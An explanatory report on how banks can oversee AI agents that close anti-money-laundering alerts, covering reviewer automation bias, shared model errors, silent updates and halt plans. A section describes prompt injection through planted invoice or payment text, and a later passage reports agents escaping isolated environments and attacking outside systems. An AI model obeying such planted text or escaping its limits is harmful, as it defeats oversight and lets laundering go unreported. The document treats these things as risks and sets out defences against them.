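Some coverage gives the total as €76.5 million instead of €41.9 million. Punto Informatico's *Riciclaggio di denaro* attributes the larger figure to the Guardia di Finanza, Italy's financial police, who say proper controls could have intercepted the money. Their investigation began in 2024 with an inspection of Revolut's cryptocurrency company. They alleged more than a million breaches of the rules on customer checks and record-keeping there, and 60 failures to report suspicious transactions. Italy's economy ministry could impose penalties for these but hasn't opened proceedings,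 because Revolut has until 2027 to object.

Revolut must now carry out a 15-point plan supervised by two court-appointed administrators. It has 60 days to submit its own action plan, and the administrators have 90 days to fully assess its AML controls. The next hearing is on 25 February 2027. Lithuania's central bank had already fined Revolut €3.5 million in April 2025 for weaknesses in how it monitored customers and transactions.

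Revolut said it had noted the decision and would cooperate fully with the Italian authorities. It said it couldn't comment on specific proceedings and that its Italian services were running normally. Punto Informatico's *Revolut e amministrazione giudiziaria* adds that the court issues such orders without warning the company, and that Revolut was still studying this one with its advisers. In a statement quoted by Lichtenberg, the bank also said it takes its AML controls "extremely seriously".

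Reuters doesn't mention AI agents in its account of the failures. The period begins in 2021, before any bank had language models that could investigate an alert. Il Post notes that many of Revolut's checks are automated, but that could refer to fixed rules. The order is therefore no evidence either way on whether Revolut's nine agents miss crime. Revolut could find out by running them on the 24 customers' records as they stood before the police became involved.

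Revolut reported none of the 24 suspects. If its controls had caught even one in five customers like these, the chance of catching none of the 24 would be about 0.5%, so bad luck is a poor explanation. This calculation assumes that investigators chose the 24 without regard to whether Revolut had reported them. If they looked for people the bank had missed, the count would be zero however good its controls were. The administrators could settle this by taking every Revolut customer who appears in an Italian laundering case and counting how many the bank had reported beforehand.

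## Why human reviewers miss agents' errors and what helps

Quality sampling catches a wrongly closed case only if the reviewer notices the error, and reviewers often don't. In two recent experiments, people who checked an AI's work let through at least 60% of its errors.

### Why people agree with a wrong closure

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls errors of commission and errors of omission. Suppose an agent closes an alert about a $40,000 deposit, explaining that the customer sold a van. A reviewer who accepts this explanation even though the file has no record of a sale makes an error of commission. A reviewer who overlooks the customer's second account because the agent never mentioned it makes an error of omission. Errors of omission are harder to avoid because the reviewer has to look for something the agent left out.

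Even diligent people can make these mistakes. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises earlier research that attributes automation bias to limited attention. People are most likely to skip their own check when they already have a lot to think about.

People also miss more when there is seldom anything to find. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an early experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more willing to answer that nothing was there, although they could tell targets from distractors about as well as when targets were common. Professionals did not do reliably better than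 novices. The smaller studies reported larger effects, so the average is probably somewhat exaggerated. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed most misses to wandering attention.

At the example bank, agents wrongly close 100 of 85,000 alerts a month, and seven people check the 5% sample. Each reads about 600 cases a month and comes across a wrong closure roughly once every six weeks. Wrong closures are much rarer than the targets in most of the experiments, which appeared in 2 to 5% of the images. Rarity is less of a problem with escalated alerts, because nearly a fifth of them are truly suspicious and an overseer who reads 15 a day sees about three.

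The agent's writing makes its errors harder to catch. When a fixed rule flags three deposits and their total, the analyst has to work out what they mean. An agent provides a finished argument for closing the case, and fluent explanations seem more credible. The analyst then looks for faults in that argument instead of asking what could explain the deposits. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes the same risk in scientific work, where a reviewer may anchor on the agent's framing instead of testing the claim.

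### Three experiments with deliberate errors

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six programming tasks each. The coding agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible check in two, and passed the check but contained a hidden defect in two. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects, and rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of the tasks where they missed one.

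A visible failure made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after such a failure, but just one of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Only six people did those 11 tasks, so the real drop may well be smaller. Still, a reviewer of closed alerts will usually see hundreds of correct cases between two wrong ones.

In a much larger experiment, reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked ten figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' emissions reports, among which the researchers had planted errors. Participants caught 82% of the simple errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of the figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that broke the definitions printed at the bottom of the screen. If compliance reviewers are similar, they will usually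 notice that an agent wrote $7,200 instead of $2,700 but often miss that the money doesn't fit the customer's business.

Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors to review AI-drafted replies to 18 messages from fictitious patients. Four drafts contained errors. At least 13 of the doctors missed each one, according to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that the doctors sent 35 to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and that 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. All but one doctor sent at least one reply with an error, according to Medical Economics.

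### How far this applies to compliance staff

None of the participants in these studies were looking for money laundering. Most research on oversight uses artificial checking tasks, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out, and participants have little reason to care about the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that showed automation bias and four that didn't. The four that didn't all gave experts tasks that fitted their work. Among the other nine, the evidence of bias was much weaker where experts did tasks of that kind.

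Compliance analysts could therefore do better than crowd workers, but that isn't assured, since the doctors were experts at a familiar job and still missed about two thirds of the errors. The research on rare targets is less directly relevant, since searching a picture is very different from reading a case file. Caruso and colleagues also found a smaller effect when people got no feedback after each answer, and compliance reviewers seldom get any.

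There is little direct evidence from AML staff. During one month in which three analysts used the system in *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, the share of alerts that proved worthwhile rose from 61% to over 89%. If the analysts themselves judged which alerts were worthwhile, part of that rise could have come from the system's explanations persuading them. Nobody tested whether the analysts would notice a wrong explanation.

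*AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (Bagashvili, 2025) reports an experiment in which 52 AML employees of a Georgian bank did five common tasks, such as tracing a company's owners. The experiment compared work done with and without a language model, which doesn't show whether staff catch the model's mistakes. The design is also unclear, because the abstract describes two randomly assigned groups but the analysis relies on paired tests, which normally compare the same people under both conditions.

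A bank that wants to know how many errors its own reviewers miss will have to measure it.

### Hiding the verdict and showing the records

*Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on wrong advice when they had to decide before seeing it. This supports hiding the agent's conclusion until the reviewer has decided, which a bank can do for some alerts during a limited release.

Hiding the agent's verdict achieves nothing when all the cases come from a sample of closed alerts, because the reviewer knows that the agent closed every one. The bank can fix this by mixing in escalated alerts, which someone has to read anyway. This also makes suspicious cases less rare. If the example bank adds 750 escalated alerts to the 4,250 closures in its sample, about 150 of the 5,000 cases will be truly suspicious, or 3%, up from 0.12%.

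Reviewing a case from scratch takes longer. If each closed case takes 20 minutes instead of 10, the example bank needs seven more people. The bank could instead hide the verdict on only a fifth of the sample, which would require one or two more people, and compare how many errors reviewers find with and without the verdict.

Showing evidence can save time. In *ContextBuddy* (2025), a tool that pointed out the relevant features of computer security alerts raised people's accuracy in judging them from 65.4% to 86.5% and cut their average time from 187 to 142 seconds. Another version, which participants understood as showing two views of the same alert, left accuracy at 65.4% and saved almost no time.

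An agent's explanations don't always help reviewers catch its errors. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. An explanation such as "The customer sold a van" should therefore link to the sale contract and the matching payment. The reviewer should also be able to search the original records, because the agent can't highlight an account it overlooked.

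### Planting known suspicious cases

Airports in many countries use a system called Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of weapons into the X-rays of real bags. Screeners learn immediately when they have found a fake, and those who fall below a monthly standard get more training. A bank can test its reviewers in a similar way by taking the invented laundering cases it uses to test agents, attaching the kind of confident closing note an agent would write, and adding them to the reviewers' queues. The bank has to keep track of which cases are invented, or an investigator may end up drafting a SAR about a customer who did nothing wrong.

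Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. Students searched for a rare letter among similar ones, and the researchers sometimes added trials in which the letter was always present and the student got feedback. In an experiment with 32 students, detection of the real targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant increase in false alarms.

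When students searched for two letters and the researchers planted only one of them, the students got no better at spotting the other. A bank that plants only structuring cases may therefore not help its reviewers spot shell companies. It should vary the planted cases and base some on mistakes its agents have made.

Other results are less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding known cases was no better than having two people screen each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that in earlier research, bursts of frequent targets improved detection but caused more false alarms. At a bank, these false alarms would be innocent cases that reviewers reopen.

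Planted cases measure how often reviewers catch errors, so they are useful even if they don't make anyone more attentive. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 in a month, the measured catch rate is 70%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 88%. A manager shouldn't rank two reviewers by such numbers, since one who caught 16 may be no better. The team's rate is more reliable. If all seven reviewers get 20 planted cases each and catch 98 of the 140, the likely range is about 62% to 77%. Reading these cases takes the team about 23 hours a month.

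With a 70% catch rate and a 5% sample, a wrongly closed case has a 3.5% chance of being found (0.05 × 0.70). Of the example bank's 100 wrong closures, reviewers would find three or four. If the bank multiplied these by 20 to allow for the sample, it would estimate about 70 wrong closures instead of 100. It also has to divide by the catch rate. Even the corrected estimate will be too low if the planted cases are easier to spot than the agents' real mistakes.

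### Limits on speed, rewards and rotation

*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that review quality can fall when requests for approval come too often or under time pressure. A limit on cases per hour is necessary if reviewers would otherwise have only seconds per case, but the evidence that extra time improves reviews is weaker than one might expect.

In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, though part of that difference may be the time it took to repair the code. Beck and colleagues' participants spent 55 seconds on average whether they were right or wrong. Becker and colleagues report that, in earlier experiments, making people wait before they answered didn't stop them from missing rare targets. A bank should limit caseloads so that reviewers have time to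 work carefully, but it shouldn't assume that more time will make them pay attention.

Financial incentives have also had mixed results. Beck and colleagues offered half their participants a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%, but this made no meaningful difference. A larger bonus might have worked. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that higher rewards for rare targets improved detection, though rarity had a stronger effect than reward.

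Making disagreement less work may be more useful. Beck and colleagues required some participants to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's, and those participants rejected fewer figures. They accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer right ones, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. In AML that would be a bad result, because missing a launderer does far more harm than an unnecessary second look. If approving a closure takes one click and reopening it takes a two-page form, reviewers will reopen too few cases. The bank could instead ask for two sentences of reasoning for either decision.

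A bank can reward reviewers for justified disagreement with an agent by having a second investigator judge whether they had good grounds, regardless of how the case turned out. For example, a reviewer who reopens a case because three senders appear unrelated deserves credit even if they turn out to be cousins. Rewarding every disagreement would encourage reviewers to reopen every case.

The main evidence for rotating tasks is the link between mind wandering and missed targets. An overseer who spends the morning on escalations and an hour after lunch on closed cases may stay more alert than one who reads closed cases all day. This is plausible and takes little effort to try, but none of these experiments tested it. Expertise also limits rotation, since someone who only knows how to review name matches can't usefully review company networks.

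### Signs of rubber-stamping

Deloitte considers rubber-stamping, where reviewers approve cases without really checking them, a particular risk in banks' high-volume work. Managers can't detect it from a log of approvals, so they look for indirect signs, each of which can mislead.

| Sign | What may be wrong | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Near-total agreement with the agent | The reviewer approves everything | The agent is nearly always right |
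| Very short reviews | The reviewer reads only the summary | Two different birth dates take seconds to compare |
| Unopened records | The reviewer trusts the agent's account of them | The screen already shows the relevant page |
| Identical comments | The reviewer pastes the same text without thinking | Similar cases call for similar comments |
| Many approvals within a few minutes | The reviewer is clearing a backlog | The reviewer reads a batch first, then enters the decisions |

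Agreement with the agents is one of the worst measures of how well people review, though it is the most tempting. A perfect reviewer of the example bank's closures would agree with the agents 99.9% of the time, almost the same rate as someone who approved every closure without looking. Lower agreement isn't necessarily a good sign either. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), two people independently judged the same 60 test cases and agreed on 83%. If they had passed and failed cases at random, at the same rates, they would have agreed on about 74%. Their kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was therefore only 0.36 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

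Review time is hard to interpret because people work at different speeds. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), three professional fraud analysts took very different amounts of time per transaction but did not differ significantly on the main measure of performance. Logs of clicks and typing are also hard to interpret. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants who fixed a hidden defect spent 62% of the task not typing, probably because they were reading, compared with 43% for those who missed it.

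A change in one reviewer's habits is more informative than a comparison between colleagues. If a reviewer who normally takes 12 minutes on company cases starts taking four, the manager has a reason to ask why and can send that reviewer more planted cases to check whether the catch rate has also fallen. These signs help a manager decide whom to test but are a poor basis for discipline. Reviewers who know that the software counts opened documents will soon learn to open them all, whether or not they read them.

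### Where experienced investigators will come from

Many investigators learned the job at Level 1, where they read thousands of ordinary alerts and became familiar with how food trucks, students and small importers use their accounts. If agents do that work, a bank can rely on its experienced staff for some years, but it stops training their replacements. It can hire from competitors, though that won't work for long if they have also handed Level 1 to agents.

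Dissanayake and colleagues' results suggest that this matters for oversight. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no difference. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the pattern is plausible, because a reviewer can't notice that an agent's explanation of a company's payments is wrong without knowing what a correct one would look like. Karataev (2026), in *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks*, likewise argues that success increasingly depends on recognising when not to trust the machine.

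Existing staff may lose skill too. One of the 12 people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said, "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". Trainees who learn from an agent's summaries may overestimate what they know. *Trusting the Tool* cites research on office work in which people with fluent AI help felt they understood a great deal but learned the least.

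Level 1 work was never ideal training, because clearing 10,000 name matches teaches an analyst very little after the first few hundred. A bank could train analysts better by giving them a varied selection of alerts to investigate without the agent and then having them discuss the alerts with an experienced colleague. At the example bank, 2,000 such alerts a month at 20 minutes each would take the time of six or seven people, on top of its 56 overseers. The work would also give the bank a fresh set of human decisions to compare with the agents'. But the usual business case for agents leaves out this expense, and it is the easiest one to cut in a bad year.

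### How often people were wrong before

Compliance review was not very reliable when people did everything, either. Analysts got tired, worked too fast and disagreed with one another. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. In *ContextBuddy*, people working without the tool got about a third of the security alerts wrong, and none correctly recognised the false positives.

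*CoworkerBench* (2026) compared 54 people with 11 AI agents on simulated days of office work. The people passed 69% of the technical checks and the agents 95%, but they scored about the same on checks that called for discretion and fairness (56% and 57%). The people worked against a sped-up clock, which probably lowered their scores, and had an AI assistant on most of the days, so the results don't measure unaided human work. They still suggest that giving routine technical steps to a person is no longer the safe default.

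Error rates for AML analysts are much harder to find. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud in instant payments, had to assume how often analysts stop a fraudulent payment, such as 85% of the time when a criminal has taken over an account and 55% when the victim was tricked into paying. It also assumes a median review time of six minutes because its developers knew of no public source. A bank that hasn't tested its own analysts therefore has little published data to use instead.

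The reply is still a serious one. Suppose the example bank's analysts used to miss 30% of the 3,000 suspicious alerts each month, or 900, and its agents miss about 100. The agents would be a large improvement even if reviewers never found any of those 100. But the bank relies on its reviewers to estimate how many alerts the agents miss. If reviewers catch only half of the errors in the cases they review and the bank doesn't correct for that, it will estimate about 50 missed alerts instead of 100.

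## Failures that affect every agent at once

A bank can estimate how many suspicious alerts its agents miss in a normal month by re-examining closed ones, but a single fault can make every agent misjudge the same kind of case on the same day. Teams of analysts rarely fail this way. If one analyst out of 50 wrongly assumes that large payments to gift card shops are harmless, the mistake affects about 2% of those alerts, and a colleague may well correct it. If an AI agent makes the same assumption, every copy of it does too, and the bank closes all such alerts until someone notices.

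Copies of a model don't always give the same answer to the same question. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, ran five models repeatedly on financial tasks with deliberate randomness turned off. Two small models produced identical text every time, but the largest was consistent in only 12.5% of runs. The test counted any change in wording, so many of the differences may not have mattered. This variation can change the decision on a borderline alert, but it won't correct a mistake that the model makes nearly every time.

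### What a second agent adds

Suppose 1,000 alerts are truly suspicious. One agent would wrongly close 10% of them, and a second agent that checks closures would miss 5%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss 0.5%, or five alerts. If the second agent misses only alerts that the first also missed, both miss 5%, or 50 alerts. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use these error rates to illustrate the tenfold range, and give a formula for everything in between:

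share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is zero if they are unrelated. With a correlation of 0.3, both agents miss about 25 of the 1,000 alerts. The second agent still catches three quarters of the first one's mistakes, so it is worth having, but five times as many mistakes get through as the bank would expect if it assumed the errors were unrelated.

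Using a checker model from another developer gives only limited protection against shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true-or-false claims, partly by reading the models' internal activity. On one measure based on that activity, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. On another such measure, that share rose slightly. A bank choosing a checker should therefore give more weight to its accuracy than to its developer.

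Other research also finds that different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one dataset, compared with 33% expected from guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 87% agreement among models on wrong answers in a legal test. A vote among 15 models got 84% of the questions right, while the best single model got 91%.

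Adding more models does little to prevent shared failures. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates that nine models provided about as much information as two independent ones. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. By the same method, panels of ten people provided as much information as four to six independent people. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that 67 models all failed the same 5% of a set of mathematics problems, about 2.5 times the share predicted from correlations between pairs of models.

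None of these studies used AML alerts, and newer models may behave differently. But all 14 models in Bretton AI's test failed the same 24 cases, so a bank shouldn't assume that its own two agents will fail on different cases.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that doesn't require knowing the correct answer. A bank could ask an agent whether a customer's payments fit the stated business and, in a separate run, whether they don't. If the agent says yes both times, at least one answer is wrong. The check can't catch an agent whose wrong answers are consistent with each other.

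### Updates that shift decisions

Agents can start deciding differently when the supplier changes the model or when the bank edits the prompt, the written instructions they work from. Even changes that look harmless can have this effect. In April 2026 Anthropic told its coding agent, Claude Code, to keep final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that weeks of internal tests had found no problem, but broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one measure. The company withdrew the instruction after four days. A bank could make the same mistake by asking its agents for shorter case notes.

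The escalation rate may not reveal such a change. Suppose the old and new versions of an agent both escalate 15% of the example bank's 100,000 monthly alerts but disagree on 4% of them. Each month the new version closes 2,000 alerts that the old one would have escalated and escalates 2,000 that the old one would have closed, so the overseers' workload stays the same. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring this disagreement directly, as the share of test cases that two versions decide differently. People then have to read those cases, because the new version may be right.

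A bank can do this before an update only if it knows one is coming. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer their own models over the internet. All nine have dated or numbered versions, but only five document a fixed version that customers can keep using. None lets an outsider verify that the model it runs is the one it tested and published results for. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) estimates that users take from a day to several weeks to detect an unannounced change, and suggests watching for signs such as a change in the length of the model's answers.

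The bank should use a fixed version of the model where it can. It should test each new version on old alerts, then try it on a small share of live alerts while the old version handles the rest. The bank can also run an open model, as Revolut does, and keep it unchanged for years. If another company hosts that model, the bank should ask about changes to how it runs, because Abraham and Bucknall found that hosts don't fully disclose changes such as compressing a model to make it cheaper to run.

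### Faulty and missing data

Missing data usually makes customers look more innocent. If a database stops receiving records of foreign transfers, an account that sends money abroad every day will appear to send none. An analyst who reads 15 such files in a day might notice how few transfers they show. An agent usually handles one alert at a time and has nothing to compare it with. Preventing agents from closing alerts after a failed search doesn't help, because the search succeeds but returns an incomplete history.

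Coinbase Europe, part of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, had a comparable problem with ordinary software. The company said three coding errors caused five of its 21 monitoring scenarios to screen only part of customers' activity in 2021 and 2022 (The Block, *Central Bank of Ireland fines Coinbase Europe $25 million*, 2025). More than 30 million transactions, worth over €176 billion, went without proper monitoring, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Coinbase said it fixed the errors within two to three weeks of finding them. Checking the affected transactions took almost three years and led to 2,708 suspicious transaction reports.

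A fault in one company's software can also affect a sister company. Place (2026) reports in *SEC fines BofA's Merrill Lynch $7.5M over AML lapses* that a shortcoming in Bank of America's monitoring software left hundreds of millions of dollars in suspicious activity at Merrill unreported.

The simplest protection is to compare, each day and for each type of payment, the number and value of payments the bank made with the number and value that reached the monitoring system. A rule that normally produces 50 alerts a day and suddenly produces none also needs an explanation.

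Agents can also pass bad data to one another. Deloitte warns that a KYC agent that learns a false rule may influence AML agents. For example, it might rate a group of shell companies as low-risk, which could lead the AML agents to close alerts. The file should show which agent or person set each rating, when, and on what evidence, so the bank can find every decision that relied on a bad rating.

### Planted text and predictable agents

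Compliance agents read invoices, websites and payment references written by the people they are investigating. Some of that text may be written to influence the agent's decision, an attack called prompt injection. An analyst would probably find such text strange and investigate further, but an agent may follow it, and other copies of the agent are likely to do the same. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the security of agents that handle money and describes how attacks on an agent's reasoning can lead to financial losses and compliance failures.

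Warning signs include closing notes that repeat a document's claims without other evidence, and agents that take actions the case didn't require. To limit the damage, the bank can block the agent that reads outside documents from using the tool that closes alerts, and enforce the closure rules in ordinary code. It should also send a case to a person if any text in it appears to address an AI.

Criminals can also learn which kinds of alerts agents close by noticing which activity has no consequences. They have long done this with fixed rules, for example by splitting deposits to stay under a reporting threshold, which is called structuring. Human analysts were harder to predict because they were inconsistent. Agents that treat similar cases alike are fairer to customers, but a criminal who finds a gap can use it repeatedly.

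This may show up as a growing number of alerts closed with the same explanation, especially for recently opened accounts. The bank should keep its criteria for closing alerts confidential, review linked accounts together and randomly sample every type of closure. It should also retest its rules regularly, because a type of alert that was nearly always innocent last year may not be now.

### Incidents so far

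As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of AI agents failing in AML monitoring at a financial firm. The closest precedents involve older software, such as the triage system at Community Federal Savings Bank that closed alerts it should have passed on. Law360's *BofA's $1.2B AML Fine Shows Perils Of Tech Overreliance* similarly uses Bank of America's penalty to warn against relying on monitoring technology without proper oversight and investigators who have real authority.

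The AI supplier Anthropic disclosed that its agents escaped from isolated environments three times and attacked other companies' systems, according to *Anthropic's model breakout another wake-up call for banks* (Crosman, 2026). These agents weren't doing compliance work, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often an agent would wrongly close an alert, but they show why a bank should limit what its agents can reach.

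The lack of known AML cases isn't very reassuring, because few banks used agents until recently, wrong closures are hard to detect, and penalties arrive late. Coinbase's coding errors date from 2021 and 2022, but the fine came in November 2025. With a similar delay, a failure that began this year would become public around 2030.

### One supplier, many banks

If all of a bank's agents depend on one supplier, an outage there stops them all. Khatchadourian and Franco cite a faulty configuration in Microsoft's Azure cloud that disrupted AI services, including Copilot, in October 2025. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *Banks Are Embracing AI* that American and European regulators are examining how banks use agents and how well the banks can recover from serious disruptions. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires financial firms to have exit strategies for technology suppliers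 that support critical functions.

A second supplier is the obvious backup, but the bank has to test that supplier's model to the same standard beforehand and check that the two suppliers don't rent the same data centres. This backup protects against outages much better than against shared mistakes.

Banks that use the same models also create a risk for the whole system. Suppose a launderer opens accounts at ten banks, each with a 30% chance of missing the activity. If the banks' mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million. If the banks use the same agent and always make the same mistakes, that chance is 30%.

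Shared errors can also harm innocent customers. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with almost none if the employers had ranked them at random. Some of those applicants may have been poorly qualified, but a customer with an unusual but legal income could similarly be rejected by every bank.

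The Milan court could compare Revolut with other lenders that had reported the same suspects. If those lenders had used the same agents and made the same mistakes, the court might have had no reports to compare. A single bank can't do much about this, but supervisors could at least track which models banks rely on.

### Who can stop the agents

Any overseer should be able to halt the agents without asking permission, since an unnecessary halt usually causes only a few hours' delay. Restarting them should require both the AML officer (or a deputy) and someone outside the team that runs the agents. The agents also work nights and weekends, so the software needs to halt them automatically when certain measures cross a limit. The limits below are judgements for the example bank.

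| What to watch | Normal result | Halt the agents at |
|---|---|---|
| 100 settled suspicious alerts, rerun every day | About 3 misses | 10 misses |
| Share of new alerts escalated in a day | 13.5 to 16.5% | Below 12% or above 18% |
| Share of payments that reach monitoring | Over 99.9% | Below 99% |
| Wrong closures with the same cause in a month's sample | 0 or 1 | 3 |
| Closures influenced by planted text | 0 | 1 |

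The range for the escalation rate accounts only for random variation, and a real bank's range will be wider because the mix of alerts changes. The daily test uses stored records, so it detects a change in the model or prompt but not a broken data feed.

The bank doesn't always have to stop all the agents' work. If only one type of alert is affected, it can halt the agents for that type. If the agents' judgement is at fault but their searches still work, it can remove the tool they use to close alerts and let them keep gathering records for people to read.

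During a halt, no waiting alert closes automatically. Overseers start with alerts that are holding up a payment or keeping an account frozen, then turn to customers whose money is still moving. They should also mark the agents' unfinished files so that nobody mistakes an incomplete search for one that found nothing suspicious.

### A three-day halt at the example bank

The example bank receives about 4,760 alerts per working day, so if its agents halt for three days, about 14,300 alerts build up. At 20 minutes each, the bank's 56 overseers would need about 17.5 working days to clear them if they did nothing else. By the time they finished, about 10,400 new escalations from the restarted agents would be waiting.

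The bank therefore can't plan to read every alert by hand. In the three days, the overseers can read about 2,450 alerts and should choose the most urgent. The repaired agents can then handle the other 11,800 or so. The whole team would need about two and a half extra days to read the alerts these agents escalate and check a sample of those they close, and it could cover that time with overtime. If a bad update caused the halt, restoring the previous version may end it within hours.

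This plan fails if the fault takes weeks to fix, so the bank also needs spare capacity. To clear the whole three-day backlog by hand within a week, while the existing 56 people did their normal work, it would need 196 more. Keeping them on the payroll would cancel most of the savings from the agents. A more realistic target is to read all urgent alerts by hand for as long as the halt lasts. If a quarter of alerts are urgent, that takes about 82 people, or 26 more than the bank has.

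Those 26 people could be former analysts who now work in other departments, or an outside firm's staff on a retainer. They need system access and regular practice, such as handling one type of alert without the agents for a day every few months. The bank should check that the outside firm doesn't use the same model for its own reviews. EU firms will have to notify their supervisor before outsourced work starts, so a bank there can't wait for an emergency to make these arrangements.

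A small firm with 1,500 alerts a month and two overseers would need just over seven working days to clear a three-day backlog. It would recover faster than the large bank because it employs two people for less than one person's normal work. If one is on holiday, clearing the backlog takes twice as long.

### Reopening past closures

The bank also has to find the alerts that the agents closed before anyone noticed the fault. It should go back to the last time it knows they worked properly, such as the last daily test they passed. The log shows which version of the model and prompt closed each alert. If the fault was in the data, the bank looks for closures that relied on the affected records. If someone planted text, it looks for other cases with the same document or sender.

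Suppose a bad update goes unnoticed for ten working days. The agents close about 40,500 alerts in that time, and rereading them at ten minutes each would occupy all 56 overseers for 25 working days. The bank can instead have the repaired agents review every alert again. If the agents escalate 2%, people have about 810 alerts to read, which takes the team one day. People should also check a random sample of at least 300 alerts that the repaired agents closed again, because the repair may be incomplete.

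Some of the reopened cases will lead to late SARs, and the bank may also have to tell its supervisor about the fault. In the Coinbase case, the Central Bank of Ireland said firms must report such system failures without delay. The bank should file the first reports before it finishes reviewing the closures, since money may still be moving through the accounts involved.
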